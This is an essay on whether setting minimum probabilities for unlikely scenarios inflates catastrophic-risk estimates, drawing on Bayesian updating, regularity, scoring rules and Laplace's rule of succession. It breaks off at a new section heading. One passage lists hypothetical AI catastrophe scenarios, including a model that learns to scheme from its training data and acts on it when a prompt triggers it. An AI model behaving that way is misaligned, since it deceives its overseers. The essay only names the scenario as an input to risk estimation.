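# Whether assigning nonzero probability to unlikely catastrophes distorts risk estimates

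## The question and a worked example

People who assess catastrophic risk assign probabilities to events such as a pandemic that kills a billion people, an asteroid impact or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Many of these events have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. An assessor can instead list the ways the catastrophe could happen, assign a probability to each and add them up. Many assessors refuse on principle to assign zero to anything, so they have to choose a small number instead. If the list is long, these choices can affect the total more than anything the assessors know about the catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that very low probabilities cause problems even when scientists calculate them carefully, but here the assessors choose the numbers without calculating them.

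### A minimum for disasters, and a reader's doubt

A comment on the essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, from the newsletter From the New World, states the problem clearly. The essay is undated but probably comes from July or August 2024, since it links to a post from early July and the comment mentions a database from that August as a recent release. The essay's author is presumably Brian Chau, a former mathematician and machine learning engineer who runs the organisation Alliance for the Future, because the newsletter directory Reletter lists him as the newsletter's writer.

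Chau disputes the idea that if a kind of disaster has precedents, an unprecedented one orders of magnitude larger must still have a probability of at least 5% or at least 1%. He thinks people on all sides accept this idea without argument, and he takes it to be the crux of his disagreement with what he calls the "low percent x-risk" community (x-risk, or existential risk, is roughly the risk of human extinction or something equally final). As he describes them, these people doubt every individual story about AI catastrophe but still have a general worry. He argues against the minimum on the grounds that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1, as with the chance that a long series of coin flips all land heads, and that past scientific and industrial revolutions all hit diminishing returns. The historical argument, if it works, is a reason to think AI catastrophe in particular is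 unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether a 1% minimum is reasonable for disasters in general.

Other writers do use such minimums. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone reasonably uncertain should assign at least a 1% chance to artificial superintelligence arriving within five years. A commenter replies that the probability for any single decade should start very small, because there are so many decades in which it could arrive. Their dispute is about the arrival of a technology, not a catastrophe, but the 1% also seems to come at least partly from a view about how unsure one ought to be.

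The commenter under Chau's essay belongs to the low-percent community and is convinced that very low probabilities can be reasonable. The commenter reports no special reluctance to assign zero to existential risk as a whole, but probably some reluctance to assign it to specific scenarios, and reaches a low total by adding those up. The scenarios include an AI agent trained towards the wrong goal, which turns out to be incompatible with life; someone unhinged who builds a destructive system on purpose; and a model that learns to scheme from its training data and does so when some prompt triggers it. The commenter can't tell whether these get nonzero numbers because there are good arguments about each event, or only because of a reluctance ever to write zero.

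Chau argues against setting a minimum probability for the catastrophe as a whole, whereas the commenter has found a minimum on each scenario, which is harder to notice. Someone could accept Chau's essay, give up the 5% minimum on the total, and then get back to 5% by assigning 0.5% to each of ten scenarios.

### The terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Most people's credence that the next coin toss will land tails is 0.5. Whether 0 and 1 themselves count as probabilities is disputed, and *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* argues that they do not. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the credence that the claim is true to the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

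Bayes' rule says how to change a credence when evidence comes in, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 1% that a dam will fail this year, which is odds of 1 to 99, and an inspector then finds a crack. If half the dams that fail within a year have such a crack and 5% of other dams do, the Bayes factor is 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, so the credence rises to 10/109, or about 9.2%.

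The crack is event-specific evidence, meaning a fact or argument that makes one particular scenario more or less likely than an arbitrary scenario with no evidence for or against it. The engineer's feeling that she doesn't know much about dams doesn't count, because she could say the same about bridges and most other things that might collapse.

A scenario is one described way in which the catastrophe could come about, for instance that a flood brings the dam down, at 0.7%. The total risk is the probability that at least one of the scenarios happens. When no two of them can both happen, it is the plain sum: 0.7% for a flood and 0.3% for an earthquake make 1%. (Where scenarios overlap, the plain sum is too high.)

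The last term is the floor, the smallest probability an assessor is willing to write down for any scenario, whatever the evidence. An assessor with a floor of 0.5% writes 0.5% even when one in a billion would be more accurate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal invents a character named Ed who has a high floor. Somebody on the street asks Ed for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything here, and answers 5%. The scientific estimate titotal cites is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Ed's humble-sounding answer follows a rule that any event he is ignorant about has at least a 1 in 20 chance, so he will overestimate the probability of nearly every rare event he is asked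 about. Ed is fictional, so the example can't show how common this habit is, only that a person can have a floor without having decided on one.

A form can also set a minimum probability that some users think is too high. Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog, describes an online calculator from the Global Priorities Project that asked users how likely they thought dangerous superintelligence was within a century. The drop-down menu ran from 90% to 0.01%, and users complained that they couldn't enter one in a million or one in a billion.

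### Twenty scenarios

An assessor has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe this century. She lists 20 scenarios, at most one of which can happen. She has specific evidence about three of them, and after weighing it she gives them 2%, 1% and 1%. She has no evidence about the other 17, but she won't assign zero, so she gives each a floor of 0.5%. Her total is 12.5%, of which the floor contributes 8.5 percentage points, or 68%.

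If she had used a floor of one in a million instead, the 17 scenarios would have added a total of 0.0017 percentage points, and her total would have been about 4.002%. The table shows the same list, with the same evidence, under four different floors.

| Floor | Three scenarios with evidence | Other 17 scenarios | Total risk | Share from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 21% | 81% |
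| 0.5% | 4% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 68% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 0.17% | 4.17% | 4.1% |
| One in a million | 4% | 0.0017% | 4.0017% | 0.04% |

The total differs by a factor of five between the top and bottom rows, even though the assessor has learned nothing new. A reader who sees only "12.5%" can't tell which row it came from.

If the probabilities of the scenarios with evidence add up to S, and n scenarios without evidence are each assigned a minimum probability f, the total is S + nf, and the scenarios without evidence make up nf/(S + nf) of it. They contribute more than the scenarios with evidence when nf exceeds S. If S is 4% and f is 0.5%, that happens at the ninth scenario without evidence.

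A floor also limits the number of scenarios, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 100%. A floor of 0.5% allows at most 200. Under Ed's floor of 5%, the assessor would have to raise all 20 of her scenarios to 5%, including the three she has studied. Her total would then be exactly 100%, so she would be certain of a catastrophe even though the floor was meant to prevent overconfidence.

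The commenter under Chau's essay proposes going through a longer list, the AI Risk Repository, and checking which entries have substantive arguments behind them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the database with 777 risks extracted from 43 taxonomies. By the time of the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), it contained over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. Many entries are far short of catastrophes and many presumably overlap, so nobody should add them up as the assessor adds her 20. If somebody did, giving each entry 0.01%, the lowest option on that drop-down menu, the total would be 7.8% for the first version and more than 16% for the later one. The total would have doubled because the compilers had read more taxonomies, whether or not AI had become more dangerous.

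The philosopher David Thorstad calls something similar the naming game. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he points out that one can almost always name more claims with high stakes and low probability. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would readily assign it a probability below 10^-100. Competing claims about the long-term future can't all be true, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and Thorstad concludes that anyone who assigns one of them a higher probability must argue for it. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom the post criticizes, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't just treat his own starting credences as the default.

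Chappell has a point, and it applies to the assessor too. She may have written 0.5% because she judged each of the 17 scenarios about as plausible as a 1 in 200 event. A critic would then have to dispute her judgement of those scenarios. But Chappell's reply doesn't help her if she would also have written 0.5% for the carols.

### Three separate questions

A figure like 12.5% runs together three things that people can disagree about.

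One question is whether a credence may ever be zero. This mostly concerns learning from evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by a number, and zero times any finite number is still zero.

Another question is how small a credence may be. Refusing to write zero doesn't answer it, because one in a million and Thorstad's 10^-100 are both nonzero. *My adventures in demonology*, a post on Anders Sandberg's blog, puts the probability that every human dies of natural causes within the same year at 10 to the power of minus 720 billion. titotal notes that someone guessing the population of Tanzania has rough limits to work within, because no country has 20 billion people, whereas the probability of an extinction event has no natural lower bound to limit a bad guess.

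An error of half a percentage point in one scenario would hardly matter, but when the assessor adds up the probabilities of many scenarios, seventeen errors of that size, all in the same direction, triple her estimate.

If the assessor raises her 17 scenarios from zero to one in a million, which is all that a ban on zero requires, the total rises by 0.0017 percentage points. Raising them from one in a million to 0.5% adds about 8.5 points. So someone can object that 12.5% is too high without defending the use of zero, and the observation that nothing is impossible gives almost no support to the 12.5% estimate.

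### The opposite mistake

Rounding real risks down to zero can also distort an estimate, by making it too low. A lack of evidence for a scenario is not evidence against it. If the 17 scenarios really do have a probability of 0.5% each and the assessor excludes them all for lack of evidence, she reports 4% and misses two thirds of the danger.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, takes an example from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. It compares a headline about panic and alarmist information with one that a journalist who put the odds at just 10% could have written, announcing a one in ten chance of a pandemic that wrecks the world economy and keeps people indoors for months. It also describes an attitude among machine learning researchers that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change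 until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise, which in practice means treating a risk as zero until the evidence for it is overwhelming.

Estimates can also be too low even when nobody assigns a probability of zero. titotal recounts that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. titotal guesses that the stages were correlated, so a candidate who got through the early ones had much better than even odds in the later ones.

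Engineers have long dealt with risks that are tiny but real. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests that buildings collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structure-years or less. (A Pascalian argument is one in which a tiny chance of enormous stakes decides everything.) The rate is that low because people keep working to prevent collapses through design, manufacture, operation and maintenance. If a builder rounded one in a million down to zero and dropped these precautions as pointless, collapses would become more likely.

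## Why zero is avoided, and how small a number may be

### Cromwell's rule and regularity

Cromwell's rule, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, is to assign a probability of 1 only to what logic can show to be true, and 0 only to what logic can show to be false. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is green cheese. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his advice to give this claim a little probability, as little as one in a million, since otherwise astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

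Philosophers have a similar requirement, called regularity, that every possible proposition gets a credence above zero. They disagree about what "possible" should mean. If it means logically possible, the requirement is too strict. Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?* that "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, yet a rational person can surely give it zero credence. If "possible" means compatible with what a person believes, the requirement is too lax. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, imagines someone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. On this reading, she could be certain of this even though her evidence is far from conclusive.

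*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) examines a version that avoids both problems fairly well. Under this version, a rational person has a credence of 0 only in propositions she is certain are false. A risk assessor can therefore give zero to a scenario that contradicts itself, such as a flood that bursts a dam whose reservoir stays empty, but not to one she merely thinks is far-fetched.

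### Learning, scoring and betting

The most familiar argument for regularity is that Bayes' rule can't raise odds of zero. If the engineer assigns zero probability to her dam failing, her odds stay at 0 to 1 even after she finds a crack and then a leak. The philosopher David Lewis objected that such a person stubbornly refuses to believe the proposition, whatever the evidence.

Easwaran thinks this argument fails. The usual formula for the credence in A after learning B is

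P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If P(A) is zero, the numerator is zero too, so the result is zero unless P(B) is also zero, in which case the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Karl Popper and others proposed theories in which conditional credences are basic and can take any value when P(B) is zero. A person's credence in A could then rise from zero if she learned something to which she had also given zero credence. Easwaran says that if nobody can ever learn such a thing, failing to respond to it isn't stubborn.

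His reply works for the infinitely precise events that philosophers mostly discuss. It doesn't help the engineer, because she gave cracks and leaks a positive credence, and even on Popper's theory, seeing them leaves her credence that the dam will burst at zero. If she also gave hallucinations some positive credence beforehand, she has to conclude that she is hallucinating even when she seems to see the dam burst.

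Another argument concerns how forecasters keep score. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event the probability p pays this penalty:

- ln(1/p) if the event happens
- ln(1/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave an event a 1% chance receives a penalty of 4.6 if it happens, and one who gave it a one in a billion chance receives a penalty of 20.7. The penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty that no number of later successes can offset.

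This depends on the choice of rule. A forecaster who pays the square of her error instead loses 1 for a mistaken zero, hardly more than the 0.98 she loses for a mistaken 1%. But even the logarithmic rule gives her no reason to inflate small numbers. If she thinks the event has probability q, her expected penalty is q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)), which is lowest when p equals q. If her real credence is one in a billion, saying 1% "to be safe" raises her expected penalty from almost nothing to about 0.01. (The reverse mistake costs more: if she believes 1% and says one in a billion, her expected penalty goes from 0.056 to 0.207.)

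The betting argument assumes that a credence fixes a fair price. If the engineer's credence that the dam will fail is exactly zero, a bet that pays a dollar if it fails is worth nothing to her, so she should consider it fair to sell that bet for nothing. But by selling it she could lose a dollar and can't gain anything. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Abner Shimony's definition, under which betting rates are strictly incoherent if someone can choose stakes at which the bettor can never win and might lose. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The engineer faces only a possible loss, so *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) uses the term "almost-Dutch Book Argument".

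Easwaran answers that someone who gives an event zero probability can decline a bet that she could lose but couldn't win. Her credences commit her only to bets at better than her fair price. At exactly that price her expected gain is zero, and she may break the tie by considering the possible loss. This seems logically right to me, but an engineer who breaks the tie this way has already admitted that the dam might fail.

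 A credence of one in a billion also avoids the trap: she then asks at least a ten-millionth of a cent for the bet.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Lindley in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* and proposes removing both 0 and 1 from the probability scale. He measures credences as log odds in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 adds 20 decibels, raising it to −20, or about 1%. The distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels, while going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10, although the second step is far smaller in ordinary probabilities.

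In log odds, 0 lies at minus infinity and 1 at plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move a person from an ordinary credence to either. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal would require mathematicians to rederive many theorems that assume the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. He doesn't think the probabilities of the outcomes anyone lists for a die add up to 1, since the die could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it.

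One can keep 0 and 1 in the mathematics and still accept his point about distance, which also counts against large floors. One in a billion is −90 decibels and 1% is −20, so an assessor who raises a scenario's probability from one in a billion to 1% because the smaller number feels arrogant has changed her credence as much as evidence with a Bayes factor of ten million would.

### Infinite coin tosses and infinitesimals

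The best-known objections to regularity involve infinitely many possibilities. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the chance that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so any positive number is too large for it. Standard probability theory gives this sequence probability zero, even though it is as possible as any other, so regularity fails. Hájek makes the same point with a dart that lands at random on the line from 0 to 1. The dart has to land somewhere, but every exact landing point has probability zero.

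Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to defend regularity with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed a number system that includes them, the hyperreals, in the 1960s. If credences can take such values, "all heads" can have an infinitesimal credence.

Timothy Williamson argued that the probability of an endless run of heads can't be infinitesimal. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so x = y/2. But the tosses from the second onwards are an endless series of fair tosses just like the full series, so Williamson says that y = x. Then x = x/2, so x must be zero. It can't be an infinitesimal, because half of an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal.

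Defenders of infinitesimals can deny that y = x because the shorter series leaves out a toss, but then they have to give different probabilities to two series that are physically alike. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) derives a similar conflict from a circle. A point rotated repeatedly by the same irrational number of degrees never returns to its starting place, so it traces out an infinite set of points. Rotating this set by the same angle gives the same set without the first point. If rotation makes no difference to probability, the two sets are equally probable, so the first point must have probability zero.

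Alexander Pruss also objects that nothing tells a person which infinitesimal to choose. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) examines this objection in detail. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) replies, in part, that Pruss gets his rival probabilities by rescaling the infinitesimal part of the original ones, and that the resulting functions are "external", which roughly means that the methods of hyperreal analysis do not apply to them.

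Hájek describes the debate as an arms race. Critics of regularity enlarge the set of possibilities, its defenders enlarge the set of numbers that can serve as probabilities, and the critics enlarge the possibilities again, for instance by throwing the dart at a line of hyperreals. He credits Pruss with a proof that, if the theory fixes its numbers in advance, the critics can always find a set of possibilities too large for regularity to hold. Defenders could choose new numbers for each problem, but Hájek considers that a big departure from standard probability theory.

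### What this means for a finite list

These infinite cases shouldn't trouble an assessor with a finite list of scenarios. Her list of 20 gives 21 possible outcomes, counting "none of them", and she can assign each an ordinary positive probability. The exact instant of an asteroid impact might have probability zero, but assessors don't list exact instants. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice. He thinks some other zero-probability cases do, and that classical probability can handle them by preserving enough regularity.

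Two less exotic objections do carry over. The first is that a person may have no credence, not even zero, in some possibility. Hájek mentions the view that people can't assign probabilities to their own free choices while they are making them. On that view, the head of a dam authority may have no number for the chance that she will order the gates to stay shut during a flood, though an observer might. Hájek's examples are controversial, but on a real list, leaving a blank or giving a range can be more honest than writing 0.5%. Regularity rules out zeros, but it gives no reason to replace a blank with a particular number.

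Easwaran points out that a number needn't express everything about a person's state of mind. He suspects that many people favour regularity because giving zero to both a contradiction and a remote possibility seems to treat them alike. But a person can give both zero and still keep track of which one she regards as possible. Similarly, an assessor may print "0%" in a table for a scenario she puts at one in a billion. The rounding does no harm if she goes back to the unrounded number when evidence arrives.

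### Thirty pieces of evidence

Suppose the engineer gives the dam's failure a credence of one in a billion, so her odds are 1 to 999,999,999. She then receives independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the dam will fail as if it won't. After 10 pieces her credence is about one in a million, and after 20 it is about 0.1%. After 29 it is 35%, and after 30 it is 52%, because 30 doublings multiply her odds by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

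The table compares other starting probabilities. It also shows how many pieces of evidence she would need if each had a Bayes factor of 1,000, and her logarithmic penalty if the dam failed before she received any.

| Starting credence | Pieces needed, Bayes factor 2 | Pieces needed, Bayes factor 1,000 | Penalty if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 20 | 2 | 13.8 |
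| One in a billion | 30 | 3 | 20.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 34 | 230 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough | Infinite |

The arguments against zero rule out only the last row. Enough evidence would convince someone who starts at one in a billion as surely as someone who starts at 1%, and Lindley's astronauts could persuade either of them. So anyone who cites Cromwell's rule to support 1% still has to explain why they didn't choose one in a billion.

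She might object that thirty pieces of evidence are too many. After ten pieces, someone who started at 1% has reached 91%, while someone who started at one in a billion is still at about one in a million. If the evidence arrives slowly and the dam fails in the meantime, the second person will have reacted too late. The pieces also have to be independent, and thirty newspaper reports that all rely on one inspector may count for little more than one piece. This delay is a real drawback of starting with too small a number, but whether one in a billion is too small depends on what she knew about the dam at the start. If the number was right, she ought to need that much evidence. The formal ban on zero does little to prevent numbers that are too small, since it permits 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a person with that credence will in practice ignore almost any evidence.

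### Twenty heads in a row

Chau's essay in From the New World defends very small probabilities with examples from coin flips and graph theory. The probability that twenty fair coins all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion. The graph theory example is a very large set of points with links between randomly chosen pairs. The probability that some route along the links visits every point exactly once is close to 0 when there are few links and close to 1 when there are many, and the range of link numbers in between is narrow.

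A universal minimum probability of 1% cannot hold, because it allows at most 100 mutually exclusive outcomes, and twenty coin tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences. Anyone with coherent credences about the tosses must give some sequences a probability of less than one in a million.

Twenty heads in twenty tosses are improbable because twenty separate events must all happen and none makes the others more likely. A disaster that can come about in any one of twenty ways is more like getting at least one head in twenty tosses, which is almost certain. The coin example therefore doesn't show that a catastrophe has a tiny probability. The random graph example has a similar limitation. Someone who knows the mathematics but is unsure which side of the threshold a network is on should have a middling credence that the route exists, even though its probability is close to 0 or 1 in nearly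 every network she considers possible.

Chau also discusses a reply that he attributes to effective altruists, including the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. They argue that however large a system is, the person reasoning about it is fallible, which limits how extreme their credence can be. Nanda calls himself a fairly firm atheist but wouldn't put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation as low as 10⁻²⁰. It is hard to see how a record of good judgement could justify such a low number. Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person who made one judgement every second of her life would make far too few to check a probability of even one in a trillion.

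Chau's first answer is that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method, which he says his opponents never do. This is a good defence of the coins, which people have tossed and studied a great deal. It is a weaker defence of his AI forecast, which rests on past industrial and scientific revolutions, because there have been far too few of them to support one in a million. His second answer is that the reply belongs in theology, and he finds it suspicious that people who use it worry about machine learning instead. But Nanda was applying it to his own atheism, so he at least seems to use it consistently.

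The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the probability a model gives from our confidence in the model. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions an enormous number of times without harm, and one commenter put the risk at 1 in 10²⁵. That figure may be good if the argument is sound, but it is a good credence only for someone equally sure that the two kinds of collision are alike and that physicists understand cosmic rays.

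The same is true of coins. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and has a credence of one in 10,000 that it has heads on both sides. Her credence in 20 heads is then about one in 9,900, roughly a hundred times what the fair-coin model gives. Her credence in 40 heads is almost the same, because nearly all of the credence in both cases comes from the possibility of a two-headed coin. Nanda's side is right about this case, but how much probability to add for such doubts is a separate problem.

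But her doubt about the coin doesn't raise every small probability. A two-headed coin can't produce a particular jumbled sequence of 20 heads and tails, so her credence in that sequence is very slightly below 1 in 1,048,576. She is equally fallible about both sequences, but she can name a way for the model to be wrong only in the case of 20 heads, where the error would make the sequence likely. Someone who invokes human fallibility to raise the probability of a catastrophe needs a reason to think that the model could be wrong in a way that would make the catastrophe likely.

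## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

An assessor who won't assign zero probability to an event that has never happened can count the occasions on which it could have happened but didn't. Statisticians call these occasions trials, and examples include a year in which a dam holds or an operation that a patient survives. Several standard formulas convert the number of trials without the event into a small probability, which appeals to assessors who don't want to choose a minimum probability by intuition. But when the event has never occurred, the result depends heavily on an assumption the assessor makes before looking at the data.

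### Three formulas

Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession gives an event that hasn't happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that the trials are independent once p is fixed. He also assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally credible before the first trial. A prior is a distribution of credence over the possible values of p before any data come in, and Laplace's is called the uniform prior.

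To derive the rule, suppose a computer picks p at random between 0 and 1, then picks another number the same way for each trial, and the event happens whenever the trial's number is below p. The first n trials all pass without the event only if p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The next trial also passes without it only if p is the smallest of n + 2 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that the next trial passes without the event given that the first n did. The chance that the event happens in the next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2).

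The same answer comes from adding two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without it, and taking the frequency. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which gives consistent results whether one works with p or with some function of it, such as the odds. It amounts to adding half an imaginary event and half a clean trial, so the estimate after n clean trials is 0.5/(n + 1), roughly half of Laplace's.

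The rule of three gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can put its probability below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

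The 3% is a probable upper bound, not necessarily her best estimate. She would get the same bound whether the complication was anatomically impossible or occurred in 2% of operations. If she copies the 3% into a list of risks, she presents the bound as an estimate.

### A hundred clean years

Suppose a certain kind of disaster hasn't happened in 100 years of records. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/102, or 0.98%, that it will happen next year, and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/101, or 0.50%.

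The random-number argument gives a 101/201 chance that the next 100 years all pass without a disaster, so the probability of at least one disaster in that time is about 50%. This is lower than the 63% that comes from applying the 0.98% estimate to every year, because under Laplace's assumptions each further year without a disaster lowers the estimate for the following year. The Jeffreys prior gives a 29% probability of at least one disaster over the same 100 years.

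| Method | Imaginary events added | Next year | Next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.50% | 29% |
| Prior with a hundredth of an event and one clean trial | 0.01 | 0.0099% | 0.7% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | None | 3.0% | 95% |

The bottom row shows how badly an upper bound can mislead when used as an estimate. If the yearly risk equaled the bound, a disaster in the next century would be 95% likely, because the bound is defined as the yearly risk at which a century has only a 5% chance of passing without a disaster.

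The other rows use the same data, but their estimates for the century differ by a factor of about 70. Each estimate is the total number of imaginary and real events divided by the total number of imaginary and real trials. When there are no real events, the numerator contains only imaginary ones. Years without an event increase the denominator and rule out a yearly chance of, say, 20%, but they hardly help an assessor choose between half an imaginary event and a hundredth of one.

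The choice of prior matters much less once there are events to count. Zio (2026), in *Non informative Priors*, teaches the uniform prior as a way to "let the data speak for itself", with the example of a pump that fails 2 times in 1,000. The uniform prior then gives an estimate of 0.30%, and Jeffreys's prior gives 0.25%. With no failures in 1,000, the estimates would be 0.10% and 0.05%, so one would be double the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* reports a similar sensitivity in the upper bounds that come from priors meant to be neutral. After 100 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 2.9% under the uniform prior and 1.9% under Jeffreys's.

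The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If a century without the event is treated as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/3 for the next century, instead of 50%.

The assessor also gets the same numbers for any event that hasn't happened in the past 100 years. Thorstad's example of compulsory Christmas carols gets 0.98% for next year and 50% for the next century too. Numbers that would be the same for any such event can't be evidence about this one in particular. Laplace recognized this when he applied his rule to sunrises. He calculated that 5,000 years of them give odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

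Laplace's rule gives inconsistent totals when an assessor applies it to a list of disasters. If none of 20 mutually exclusive disasters has happened in 100 years, the rule gives each one a probability of 1/102 for next year, which adds up to 19.6%. If she treats "any of the 20" as one event, the rule gives only 0.98%. A version of the rule for several possible outcomes keeps the total below 100%, however long the list, by adding one imaginary trial for each outcome. With 20 disasters and the outcome "none of them", each disaster gets 1/121 and the total is 16.5%. These probabilities are coherent, but the 16.5% still comes entirely from the 20 imaginary disasters, since none occurred in the 100 years.

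### A hundred components

Engineers run into the same problem when they apply one prior to many parts. Suppose a system fails if any one of its 100 components fails, and the engineers have run the whole system 50 times without a failure. Each component has therefore passed 50 tests as well. The Jeffreys estimate for a component is 0.5/51, or 0.98%. If the components fail independently, the probability that at least one fails in the next run is

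1 − (1 − 0.0098)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the engineers apply the Jeffreys prior directly to the system, its 50 clean tests give an estimate of 0.98%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 64 even though they use the same tests.

The 63% looks less reasonable if we go back to the first test. Before any data, the Jeffreys prior gives each component a 50% chance of failing, so the chance that all 100 independent components work is less than one in 10³⁰. A prior that looks neutral for one component therefore makes it almost certain that the system will fail. After ten clean tests, the engineers would still give the system only about a 1% chance of passing the eleventh. By the fiftieth clean test, their forecasts would have been badly wrong for a long time.

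Upper bounds combine just as badly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5% level. In this example, the upper bound for each component is about 5.8%, and if every component were at its bound, the system would fail 99.75% of the time. Applying the rule to the system's own 50 tests gives an upper bound of 5.8% for the whole system.

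Lloyd Philipson raised a related inconsistency in launch safety, where analysts estimate the chance that a rocket fails and endangers people. In *The failure of Bayes system reliability inference* (1996), he argued that Bayesian estimates made at different levels of a system generally disagree, and that this was a fundamental breakdown of the usual method. He suggested restructuring the method, for instance by exchanging the roles of engineering data and operating experience. *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021) recounts that other researchers accepted that the discrepancy exists but denied that it shows Bayesian methods are inadequate.

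Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, describes a system that fails if either of its two components fails. In ten tests, the first component fails once and the second never does. If an analyst gives each component's failure probability a uniform prior, the system's estimated failure probability is 23.6%. If she gives the system's failure probability a uniform prior instead, the estimate is 16.7%. According to Guarro, the estimates differ because the analyses start from different beliefs. Uniform priors on both components imply an average system failure probability of 75% before any tests, while a uniform prior on the system implies 50%. An analyst therefore can't claim complete ignorance about both the components and the system at the same time.

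When Guarro builds the system's prior from the component priors, the two analyses almost agree. He attributes the remaining gap to an approximation in his calculation, but part of it seems to be real, because an exact calculation at the system level gives 23.9% instead of 23.6%. The system's record shows one failure in ten tests without identifying which component failed, so the analyst loses some information.

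This second cause probably matters for Philipson's version. Philipson (2008), in *The “Bayesian Anomaly” and Its Practical Mitigation*, compares the levels after combining the component priors into a system prior, so a mismatch of priors can't be the whole explanation. Kim (2013), in *Bayesian reliability when system and subsystem failure data are obtained*, shows that the anomaly disappears if the analyst uses the same failure information at both levels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On investigation of the Bayesian anomaly in multiple imprecise dependent information aggregation*, also attribute the anomaly to misuse of information, in their case information from dependent sources. In the example with 100 components, nothing fails, so the system tests contain all the information in the component tests, and the whole gap between 63% and 0.98% comes from the priors.

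### Keeping the parts and the whole consistent

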